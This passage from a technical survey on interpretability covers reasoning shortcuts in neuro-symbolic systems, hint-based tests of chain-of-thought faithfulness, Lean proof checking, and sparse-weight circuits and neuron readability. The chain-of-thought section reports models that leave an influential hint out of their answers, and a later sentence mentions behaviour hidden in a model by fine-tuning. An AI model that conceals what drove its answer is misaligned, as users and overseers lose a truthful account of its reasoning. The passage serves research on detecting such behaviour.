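Suppose the network gives the first image a 0.9 probability of being a 3 and 0.1 of being a 5. It gives the second image a 0.4 probability of being a 3 and 0.6 of being a 5.

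| First digit | Second digit | Probability | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 | 10 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 | 8 |

Two rows give 8, so its probability is 0.54 + 0.04 = 0.58.

The training examples are labelled only with the sums, not the individual digits. If the correct sum is 8, a small increase in the probability that the second image is a 5 raises P(8) by 0.9 times that amount, because the first image is probably a 3. The same increase for a 3 raises P(8) by only 0.1 times that amount. Gradient descent therefore pushes the network towards classifying the second image as a 5.

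Two images can show 100 different pairs of digits, and each further image multiplies the number of combinations by ten. DeepProbLog keeps the calculation manageable by compiling the logic into a diagram that reuses repeated parts. It learned addition faster and more accurately than an ordinary network that classified image pairs into the 19 possible sums. After a small change to the program, a system trained on one-digit numbers could also add three-digit ones, with somewhat lower accuracy.

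Anyone can audit the logical half of this system by checking the rule, listing the pairs of digits behind an answer, and calculating exactly what would happen if the first digit were a 4. The other half is an ordinary image classifier with about 44,000 parameters, and the program doesn't explain why that classifier labels an image as a 3. Manhaeve and colleagues describe each half as treating the other as a black box.

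### Right answers from swapped symbols

Suppose the task is exclusive-or instead of addition, and the inputs are images of zeros and ones. Exclusive-or is 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. Suppose also that the network reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0.

| True digits | Digits the network reports | Correct answer | Program's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
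| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, use an example in which every answer is right even though every symbol is wrong. More data can't help, because the example's table already covers all the possible inputs. The example shows that even a simple task can have this problem.

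Researchers call such a solution a reasoning shortcut. It matters most when someone relies on the explanation or reuses the symbols. For example, a self-driving car might follow the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". If its network labels pedestrians as red lights, the car will still stop correctly, but its explanation will mention a red light that isn't there. If engineers reuse the network in an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will not stop for pedestrians during one.

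Switching off "red light" in this system changes the program's decision exactly as the rule predicts, so the system would do well on a transparency test that checks for this effect. It would do badly on one that checks whether symbols are named correctly, because "red light" is the wrong name. Unlike concept leakage, a shortcut can give a symbol a different meaning altogether.

### Counting the shortcuts

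Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, define a shortcut as any way of assigning symbols that fits the training answers as well as possible but differs from the true assignment. The simplest case has no probabilities. Let g be the true symbols in an input, α(g) the symbols the network reports for it, and β the program that turns symbols into an answer. Then α is a shortcut if

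- α(g) ≠ g for at least one g
- β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data

The number of shortcuts is the number of α that meet the second condition, minus one for the correct assignment. Suppose a network for exclusive-or processes both images at once. It could output any of four pairs for each of the four true pairs, which gives 4⁴ = 256 possible assignments. The answers stay correct if 00 and 11 each map to either 00 or 11 (2 × 2 ways) and 01 and 10 each map to either 01 or 10 (another 2 × 2). That makes 16 assignments, 15 of them shortcuts.

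In general, if n combinations of symbols lead to the same answer, that answer contributes a factor of nⁿ to the number of assignments that always give the right answer. For example, suppose the answer is 1 if an odd number of three bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. Each answer has four combinations, so there are 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 such assignments, and all but one are shortcuts.

The count falls sharply if the same network has to process each image separately. The network then has only four options: read both digits correctly, read each digit as the other, always report 0, or always report 1. For exclusive-or, the last two give wrong answers, so swapping the digits is the only shortcut left. With three bits, swapping fails too, because flipping all three changes whether the number of ones is odd or even.

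Separate processing also removes every shortcut from digit addition if the training data include pairs of identical digits. The network's readings of two images of the digit c must add up to 2c, and it reads both images the same way, so it must read each as c. With too few examples, shortcuts return. If the only training sums are 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, a network can get both right by reading 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4.

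This is the identifiability problem again, but here a logic program supplies the assumptions. The survey *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) reviews a theorem that if the count of shortcuts is zero, any system that fits the answers perfectly must have the right symbols. The theorem requires that the true symbols determine the answer, and that a system can't become more confident in its answer by hedging between symbols that lead to different answers. DeepProbLog meets the second condition.

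Checking that a task has no shortcuts can be very hard. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, proved that this problem is coNP-complete. A single alternative assignment proves that a shortcut exists, but proving that there are none may require ruling out every alternative, and no known method is fast in all cases. Counting shortcuts exactly is #P-complete, which is believed to be even harder.

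Their smallest example has images of the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3, each of which must get a different symbol. The only constraints are that the first and last symbols add up to 3, and that the middle two do as well. Eight assignments satisfy both. If someone labels the second image as a 1, the third must be a 2, and only the order of 0 and 3 remains open, so two assignments are left. (The paper gives four, which is the count if two images may share a symbol.)

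Takemura and colleagues show that testing swaps of two symbols can miss shortcuts, because some tasks rule out all such swaps but still allow three or more symbols to change places in a cycle. Their solver checks a task exactly before training, while a tool from Bortolotti and colleagues estimates the number of shortcuts.

### Accurate answers with inaccurate symbols

When a shortcut exists, training often finds it. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues tested DeepProbLog and two other systems: Semantic Loss, which penalizes a network when its outputs violate the logic, and Logic Tensor Networks, which replace true and false with degrees of truth. They trained each system until they had 30 models that fit the answers almost perfectly. On the three-bit task, all 90 models had learned shortcuts. On digit addition with all 100 pairs of digits, 83 to 100 percent of the models had, depending on the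 system. No models learned shortcuts when the systems processed each input separately.

They then made addition harder by training on only 16 pairs, in which both digits were even or both were odd. The even digits appeared only in the sums 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8. A network can get all of these right by reading 0 as 1, 2 as 3, 4 and 6 as 5, and 8 as 7. It can similarly read every odd digit as an even one and still get the sums right.

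The table gives DeepProbLog's F1 scores on this task, on a small task with sums and products, and on real driving scenes. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 100. All the models process objects separately.

| Task and training | Answer score | Symbol score |
|---|---|---|
| Even or odd pairs, answers only | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| Even or odd pairs, some symbol labels | 84.9 | 0.1 |
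| Even or odd pairs, labels and two other penalties | 95.4 | 96.2 |
| Sums only | 68.1 | 0.0 |
| Products only | 100.0 | 37.6 |
| Sums and products together | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Driving, answers only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Driving, with a penalty for using few symbols | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Driving, with symbol labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |

The gap is even clearer in the other two systems. On the even and odd pairs, they scored over 98 on the answers and at most 0.3 on the symbols.

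The driving dataset, BDD-OIA, has 21 yes-or-no symbols (such as "road clear" and "obstacle") and four possible actions. DeepProbLog guarantees that its actions obey the traffic rules it has been given, but the guarantee covers only the symbols. If the network misclassifies a pedestrian as something else, a rule that stops the car whenever "pedestrian" is on doesn't protect that person.

Labels for the symbols raised the symbol score by 21 points and lowered the answer score by about 3. The remaining errors probably don't all come from shortcuts, because a network trained only to predict the symbols did no better (60.3). Some labels were also poor, especially for the symbols that determine when the car may turn left.

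### What removes shortcuts

Labels are the most direct remedy, but they are expensive, and a few may not be enough. In the worst case, someone has to label every combination of symbols, because a flexible network can fit the labelled combinations and still use a shortcut on the rest. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) proposes labelling only a few examples of each symbol and having the network classify new inputs by their similarity to these examples. It proves that this removes many shortcuts if inputs with the same symbol form clear clusters in the hidden state.

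Training on several tasks that share symbols works because an assignment has to satisfy all of them. A sum of 9 leaves several pairs of digits possible, but a sum of 9 and a product of 20 leave only 4 and 5. Swapping 4 with 5 changes neither their sum nor their product, so Marconato and colleagues are not quite right to conclude in their survey that only the correct assignment survives training on the pairs 4, 5 and 3, 2 with both sums and products. Another training pair that contains a 4 but not a 5 would show which is which.

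Separate processing needs no labels, but it requires knowing which part of the input belongs to each object. That is easy with two digits side by side and much harder in a street scene. Training the network to reconstruct the image from its symbols also needs no labels. This prevents the network from using one symbol for two different digits, but it can't prevent the network from swapping symbols, because a decoder can learn to draw a 0 whenever it receives a 1.

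The latest results show progress on small tasks. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, reduced shortcuts on variants of the digit tasks by tying each network output to exactly one logical statement. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) tested digit addition in a setting where systems could confuse the order of the two digits. DeepProbLog and three other methods had symbol scores between 0.21 and 0.27 out of 1, and none came close to the correct symbols in any of ten runs. Adding prior knowledge about order raised the score to 0.92, and nine of ten runs were nearly correct. Much of that improvement came from a decoding step applied after the network, since the network's own readings scored 0.50.

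The survey compares ten remedies for shortcuts. Four had been tried on the driving dataset BDD-OIA, including symbol labels and labelled examples, and none of the four prevented all shortcuts.

If shortcuts can't be removed, a system can at least indicate when it is uncertain. For exclusive-or, a system that sees the digits 1 and 0 should give a probability of 0.5 to "1, 0" and 0.5 to "0, 1", since both fit what it has learned. But most systems treat the symbols as independent. If each digit has a 0.5 probability of being a 1, then "1, 1" has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, although that pair gives the wrong answer. To stay accurate, such a system has to be confident in one pair, which may be wrong. BEARS avoids this by training five to ten networks to find different shortcuts. If the networks disagree about a symbol, users know not to trust it.

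### Reasoning written in words

Language models also produce something like a chain of symbols when they write out their reasoning before answering. Unlike a DeepProbLog program, this text has no fixed rules connecting one step to the next. Each written word goes back into the model as input, so the text can affect the answer. But the original question also stays in the input, and something in it can affect the answer without appearing in the written steps, much as information can bypass a concept bottleneck through a side channel.

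Researchers usually test for this with hints. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a typical version, in which the model first answers a multiple-choice question without a hint. Researchers then add a sentence such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", where B is an option the model did not choose. If the model switches to B, the hint presumably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

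*Lie to Me* (2026) ran hint tests on reasoning models from several developers. These models write a long "thinking" text before giving the user a shorter answer. One automatic judge found that the models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning 69.7 percent of the time, while another method put the figure at 82.6 percent. The gap was largest, at 43 points, for hints that appeal to the model's tendency to please the user, so the rate depends heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement.

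The figures below come from a keyword search, which gives only a rough measure, but the gap between thinking and answer is much larger than this uncertainty.

| Model | Hint mentioned in thinking (%) | Hint mentioned in answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0 | 0.0 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8 | 5.3 |

A user who reads only the final answer would almost never learn about the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports overall acknowledgment rates of 87.5 percent in thinking and 28.6 percent in answers. It also cites a 2025 Anthropic study in which models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged some types of hint only 25 percent of the time, even in their thinking. All of these models are now well behind the frontier, so the rates may not apply to current models.

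*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Suppose the hint leads a model to look for facts in favour of B, and it writes those facts down and answers from them. Changing the facts would change the answer, so the text correctly describes part of the computation, but it leaves out why the model looked for those facts. A model can also mention a hint that had no influence. This is a good objection to treating hint tests as a full measure of faithfulness, but someone who wants to know why the model chose B still needs to know about the professor's hint.

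Language models can also have something close to reasoning shortcuts. In work cited by the survey, Stein and colleagues (2025) asked language models to extract symbols from an input and write a program that uses them. The models sometimes invented symbols that did not match the input and still got high accuracy.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a computer can check a model's proof, so nobody has to trust the model's account of its own reasoning. People and AI systems can write such proofs in a programming language called Lean. For example, a proof of "if A and B, then B and A" starts from the assumption "A and B", extracts B and then A, and joins them in the new order. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from a fixed rule, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't.

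The same method works for proofs that are too long for most people to follow. When an AI system writes a proof in Lean, as some did in 2026, mathematicians can check every line and study the proof's ideas.

Like DeepProbLog's logic, the kernel can't check what the names mean. If someone defined "prime number" incorrectly, Lean would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem, so people have to read the definitions and the final statement. This is usually much easier than finding a reasoning shortcut, because definitions are text that a mathematician can read, whereas the meaning of DeepProbLog's symbols depends on a network's weights.

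Checking a proof in Lean doesn't explain how a network found it. Lean's kernel checks the proof without using the network's weights, so it would accept the same proof from a random text generator. The proof also doesn't show how many other approaches failed first, or whether the network will reason correctly about the next problem. The theorem would still be true even if the network's written reasoning were misleading.

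Verifying a network's output is different from explaining how the network produced it. Verification is often enough for a theorem, but it is rarely possible for a decision about a person. No set of axioms implies that a bank should refuse a particular loan, so an applicant who suspects that the model used their postcode can't find out by checking a proof.

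## Sparse weights and readable neurons

The loan applicant needs someone to read the network itself. This is hard partly because almost everything in an ordinary network connects to almost everything else. If the hidden state has 4,096 numbers, each neuron takes input from all of them and writes to all of them. One remedy is to train the network with most of its weights at exactly zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections to follow. This may be less necessary than it looks, since several researchers argued in late 2026 that ordinary neurons are already readable.

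### Training a network with mostly zeros

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. (They are a different group from Gao, Meng and colleagues, who surveyed intrinsic designs.) After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each table and set the rest to zero. Keeping half of (0.9, −0.02, 0.4, 0.1), for example, gives (0.9, 0, 0.4, 0). The network starts dense and keeps fewer weights as training goes on, until only about one in 1,000 is nonzero in the sparsest models. Weights set to zero still receive updates, so a weight can become nonzero again if it grows larger than one that was kept.

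Sparse weights are meant to discourage superposition. Writing a concept across ten coordinates of the residual stream takes ten weights, and reading it takes ten more. A neuron in a sparse network doesn't have that many nonzero weights.

Sparse weights are different from sparse activations. A sparse autoencoder describes each hidden state with a few active features, but any feature may still interact with any other. One of the researchers explains in *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that zeros in the weights guarantee sparse interactions too. The OpenAI models also have mildly sparse activations, with about one in four nonzero.

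### Cutting the network down to one task

To measure how readable the models were, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in which a model must choose between two ways to continue some Python code. In one, it has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string, because adding to a set takes different code from adding to a string.

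For each task, a pruning algorithm looks for the smallest circuit of nodes and edges that can still perform it. A node is one neuron, one number inside an attention head, or one place where a component reads or writes a single coordinate of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. For example, a neuron that reads one coordinate and writes to another makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

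The algorithm gives every node an on-off switch and adjusts the switches by gradient descent on a loss that penalizes both wrong answers and the number of nodes left on. A node that is off outputs its average value over the training data rather than zero, so it contributes a constant but no information about the current input. The target task loss is 0.15, which a model would get by always giving the right answer a probability of 86 percent.

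At any given task loss, circuits from a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those from a dense model that predicted code equally well. The researchers also found that each circuit was both sufficient and necessary for its task. Performance held when they froze everything outside the circuit, but fell sharply when they froze only the circuit.

### How the network closes a string

The string-closing circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges and does its task almost perfectly. It works in two steps.

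1. In the first layer, one neuron is positive at any opening quotation mark. A second is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
2. In layer 10, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to decide where to attend and the second neuron's signal as the value to copy. The copied value raises the score of the matching closing mark.

The table uses invented numbers for a string that opens with a double mark. The attention weights are the softmax of the first neuron's values.

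| Token | "Is a quotation mark" | Attention weight | "Double or single" |
|---|---|---|---|
| print | 0 | 0.007 | 0 |
| Opening mark | 5 | 0.980 | +1 |
| hello | 0 | 0.007 | 0 |
| world | 0 | 0.007 | 0 |

The head outputs 0.98 × 1 = 0.98, and the positive sign means "close with a double mark". With a single opening mark, the last column would hold −1 and the head would output −0.98.

This is about as close as anyone has come to reading a learned computation in a language model down to individual weights, but the explanation covers only this task. The two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues checked the circuit's nodes on ordinary training text and found that some but not all kept exactly the same meaning. They are optimistic that a person could understand the circuit without knowing the task in advance,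 because 41 edges are few enough to inspect one by one.

### A bracket counter that loses count

Another task is to close a Python list. A flat list needs one closing bracket at the end, and a list inside a list needs two. In the circuit for this task, the starting vector for an open bracket activates a detector. An attention head in layer 2 then averages the detector's signal by attending almost evenly to all the tokens so far, and this average represents how deeply the list is nested. If the average is above a threshold, a head in layer 4 raises the score for two closing brackets.

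The head averages instead of counting, so the result depends on the length of the text. The invented example below uses a threshold of 0.2.

| Text | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Model closes with | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 8 | 0.125 | one | one |
| Nested list | 2 | 8 | 0.25 | two | two |
| Long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | one | two |
| Flat list after a comment with two stray brackets | 3 | 12 | 0.25 | two | one |

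Gao and colleagues predicted both failures from the circuit and then produced them in the full model. Long nested lists caused errors in the full model as well as the pruned one, and in dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence for the explanation than a low task loss, because the researchers used the explanation to predict mistakes that nobody had looked for.

The simplified diagram of this circuit has seven nodes and four edges, but the six channels the circuit uses have 283 edges to the rest of the network. The diagram also leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, with 1,217 more edges. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without examples of the task.

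The third circuit they read tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines it, and a later head looks up that name and retrieves the type. The researchers had chosen the three circuits because they looked simple, and each took roughly one researcher-day to interpret, including removing some leftover nodes by hand. They measured circuit size for all 20 tasks, but a small circuit isn't necessarily one that a person understands.

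### What the zeros cost

For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero shrinks the circuits but makes the model worse at predicting code. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant shrinks the circuits and improves the predictions, because each neuron has fewer connections and there are more possible positions for the nonzero weights.

The main obstacle is computing power. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much of it to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Part of the gap comes from neurons that stop responding to anything during training, which better methods might fix. But chips multiply full tables of numbers much more efficiently than tables with scattered zeros, and Gao and colleagues expect that sparse networks will probably never be as efficient as dense ones. They also found it difficult to keep circuits readable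 beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Barez and colleagues still listed this as a challenge in November 2026, when even a small open language model had billions of weights.

Larger models may also be harder to interpret. Concepts in the more complex circuits were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions, and some nodes carried information in how strongly they activated as well as in whether they activated. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that capable models may do some tasks in ways that have no simple description.

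They propose training a series of sparse models up to the ability of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, instead of a readable frontier model. The aim is to learn what kinds of circuit to look for in other models.

### Bridges to dense models

Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model with bridges connecting it to the dense model, one before each attention block and each MLP. Each bridge has an encoder, which translates the dense model's hidden state into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which translates back. The training loss penalizes inaccurate translation. It also penalizes differences between the dense model's predictions and those of hybrids, in which the computation starts in one model, crosses a bridge and finishes in the other.

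A researcher can then make a change in the sparse model, where its meaning is clear, and transfer it to the dense model. In one test, the researchers gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They set the sparse model's "double or single" channel as if the mark were single and sent the change across the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In a second test, they altered a channel that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon, and the dense model's predictions shifted in the right direction, but by less.

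These results are preliminary and come from two tasks in a four-layer model. As Gao and colleagues point out, each bridge amounts to a sparse autoencoder whose features are the sparse model's channels. Explaining the dense model through a bridge therefore again relies on a post-hoc approximation, although the circuit in the sparse model is exact.

Others add sparsity to a finished model directly. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) removes most attention connections after training while keeping the model's original loss, and warns that the resulting circuits are not complete explanations. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace a dense table of weights W with the product of two sparse tables:

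W ≈ AB

Each intermediate coordinate between A and B depends on only a few inputs and affects only a few outputs, so it can serve as a node in a circuit. The method needs less than 1 percent of the training data that competing methods use, and it worked on one table of a model with 27 billion parameters. Researchers have so far tried replacing all the attention and MLP tables at once only on GPT-2 Small, where the errors added up and they had to fine-tune the remaining weights.

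### When a pruned circuit misrepresents the model

A circuit can be small, readable and accurate without matching what the original network computes. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained sparse models on simple English stories and mostly reproduced the finding that their circuits are smaller. Drori then ran the pruning algorithm on a nonsense task, in which "is" had to follow a clause about a man and "when" had to follow a clause about a woman. No sensible language model does this, but pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did it with over 95 percent accuracy. The real version of the task, with "he" and "she", took about ten nodes.

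Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him", for Leo. Every example used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. The original model was right 81 percent of the time when both names had the same gender, so it must have been matching the first name. But many of the 77 successful pruning runs found only the rule based on the second name, which always fails when the genders are the same.

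Pruning can produce such results because it creates a new network. Removing most of the nodes shrinks the hidden state, and the rescaling step before the output then magnifies what remains, so a few weak contributions can look decisive. When Drori held the rescaling at its original strength, the circuits became much larger. Pruning also changed what some nodes responded to. One was active for male names in the original model and for female names in the pruned one.

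Drori switched nodes off by setting them to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average. Zeroing gives smaller circuits but disturbs the network more. Drori suspects that averaging would have been more faithful, though matching a pronoun to a name would then take about 100 nodes. The results therefore count against the pruning method, not sparse training. They also don't overturn the account of the bracket counter, because predictions based on it held in the complete network. A stricter test, suggested in a reply to Drori's post, is to remove many different subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, chosen at random or to do as much harm as possible. This would reveal nodes whose effects cancel out when they are all removed together.

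### Explaining one weight at a time

Circuit analysis begins with a chosen task. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked instead whether a person could describe when a single weight matters across all kinds of text. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and gave those passages to a language model, which wrote up to 100 candidate rules as short Python snippets. The rule for one weight was "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".

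Each rule has to pass two checks. Let L₀ be the model's normal loss, L₁ its loss with the weight removed everywhere, and L(rule) its loss with the weight removed everywhere except where the rule applies.

recovery = 1 − (L(rule) − L₀) / (L₁ − L₀)

The second check, the inverse, uses the same formula but restores the weight only where the rule does not apply. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. Restoring it where the rule applies brings the loss down to 2.001, and restoring it everywhere else brings it down only to 2.009. Recovery is 0.9 and the inverse is 0.1. A weight passes if recovery is at least 0.75 and the inverse is at most 0.25. The rule must also apply to at most half of all tokens, because a rule that always applies would otherwise get a perfect score.

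The table gives the percentage of nonzero MLP weights that passed. The last column includes only weights that passed reliably across ten new text samples.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori's sparse story model | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori's dense story model | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

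The comparison between Drori's two models is the most useful, because they have the same architecture and training text. Sparsity made the weights about six times as likely to pass the strictest test. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effect on the loss passed. The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31 percent, which is higher than the strict figures. Changing the language model that writes the rules shifts the rates by up to about 30 points, but the order of the four models stays the same.

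Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim conclude that most parameters in these models have an explanation, but they count the zeros as explained. In a network with 99 percent zeros, the zeros alone would bring the explained share to 99 percent. At least 85 percent of the nonzero weights failed the strictest test. Some of these may have a clear meaning that the rules can't express, such as "inside an open string", because nearly all the rules use only a token and its immediate neighbours.

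A passing rule describes when a weight matters, but not what it contributes. It can still be more detailed than a neuron's name. For example, one neuron in the code model seems simply to detect numbers, but its nine nonzero input weights have separate rules, some for one-digit numbers and others for two-digit or three-digit numbers.

### Few active neurons, products and small experts

Another way to get readable neurons is to let only a few be active at a time. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model with dense weights on short children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 neurons, 32 for every number in the hidden state, and only the eight most active pass on their values for each token.

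To test whether the neurons were readable, they had a language model describe what activated each neuron and then use the description to sort 20 new passages into active and inactive. Guessing would score 0.5. The sparse model's neurons scored 0.866, compared with 0.605 for a dense model that predicted text equally well and 0.667 for a dense model with the same number of neurons. Most of the gain must therefore come from sparsity rather than width.

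Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with a probability of 0.98. Eleven neurons preserve 95 percent of that probability when all the others are set to zero. One of the eleven is a neuron for hunger, and forcing it to a strongly negative value made "eat" much less likely and verbs such as "spin" more likely. In 14 of 15 further examples, Korznikov and colleagues found a circuit of at most 50 neurons that met the same standard, with a median size of 12. These circuits include only MLP neurons, so they leave out what attention does. They also depend on setting all other neurons to zero, which Drori found unreliable.

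The price in accuracy looks manageable. With M for the number of neurons per hidden dimension and K for the number active, the loss across 35 models roughly followed

loss = 1.70 × M^−0.038 × K^−0.015

According to this formula, a model needs only about 2.3 times as many neurons to compensate for a cut from 64 active neurons to 8. But the dense model with equal loss had an eighth as many neurons, and the formula comes from tiny models trained on children's stories.

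Bilinear layers change the neuron's arithmetic instead. An ordinary neuron's response to one input depends on whether ReLU has cut it off, which the weights alone don't reveal. A bilinear neuron has no ReLU and multiplies two weighted sums. If the sums are x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, it outputs x₁² − x₂². Every output of the layer is then a sum of products of two inputs with fixed coefficients, and standard linear algebra can rewrite it as

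output = λ₁(e₁ · x)² + λ₂(e₂ · x)² + …

where each e is a direction in the input. If only a few of the λ are large, a few directions explain the output. In 2024, Pearce and colleagues used this method to find circuits from the weights alone in image classifiers and small language models. But a layer with 4,096 inputs has about 8.4 million possible pairs for each output, and a second bilinear layer turns products of two inputs into products of four.

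A mixture of experts divides each MLP into smaller ones, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Engineers usually do this for speed, and a single neuron can still respond to unrelated things. Two designs are meant to be more readable. Monet, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2024, has 262,144 experts per layer, and switching off the experts for one subject reduced the model's knowledge of that subject but had little effect on other subjects. MoE-X, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2025, gives priority in routing to experts in which few neurons will be active. It did about as well as dense models on chess and English text, and its neurons were easier to describe.

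### How readable ordinary neurons already are

All of these designs assume that neurons in ordinary models are hard to read. That seemed clear in 2023, when an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started could interpret about 1.7 percent of a language model's neurons, even by its most generous measure. But in October 2026, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90 percent of the neurons in Qwen3-32B had one main job, another 7 percent had two related jobs, and only 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained.

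Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things developed in steps from a single concept. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later also responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last examples would call the neuron arbitrary. In image models, Cammarata found that smaller networks use broader categories instead of mixing unrelated things. For example, they have one neuron for all cars instead of several for different kinds.

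The 90 percent is an estimate from preliminary audits, and Cammarata warns against taking it too literally. The figure depends on what counts as one job and on which activations are weak enough to ignore. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to stories about other voyages.

Korznikov and colleagues, however, trained an ordinary dense MLP to imitate one from their sparse model and found that each dense neuron mixed about 150 sparse ones. This shows that a network can pack many unrelated functions into one neuron when it has to, but not that ordinary training leads to the same packing, because the dense MLP had to copy functions that a much wider layer had learned.

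In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Cammarata's colleagues at the company Goodfire (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed up with measurements of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. When they kept only the strongest 7.8 percent of the expert neurons active on each token, the loss rose by 2.9 percent. Most neurons had a single function or one that mattered far more than the rest, though Tigges and colleagues say that some really are polysemantic.

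They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways. In the first test, a language model used them to predict whether a neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95 percent of the time. This test is easy because the inactive passages were random text, and even a description as vague as "American places" would separate passages about Colorado from most random text. In the second, harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values that a language model had guessed from the description. This undid 73 percent of the damage that could be undone. In the third, new text written from the descriptions activated neurons more strongly than anything in ten billion tokens of existing text.

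At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. A neuron always adds the same vector, multiplied by its activation, and this vector kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers. In about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This claim is narrower than Cammarata's because it concerns what a neuron does on one occasion, not everything that activates it.

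*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) tested whether such neurons are useful. Neurons chosen from their descriptions and typical effects were better than a keyword search at detecting harmful text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, and helped an auditor find behaviour that someone had hidden in a model by fine-tuning it.

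### Objections to the clean neuron

inneratom-ai, which counted more neurons needed per token in larger models, points out that Goodfire's 7.8 percent figure excludes a shared expert that is active on every token. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, or 12 percent if all the neurons are selected from a single pool.

The router may also make neurons look more specialized than they are. If it sends only legal text to one expert, every neuron in that expert will seem to be about law. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens into groups with a simple clustering method that doesn't use the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent specialization in those models therefore comes from sorting the tokens. No one has yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where routing depends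 less on which token it is, so the result may differ. The check also doesn't apply to Cammarata's figure for Qwen3-32B, which has no router.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, largely accepts the findings but compares them with the field's original aims, which included anticipating harmful behaviour in situations that nobody has tested. A description that fits a neuron on ordinary text says little about what the neuron will do on text of a kind that no researcher has collected.

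### From named neurons to a behaviour

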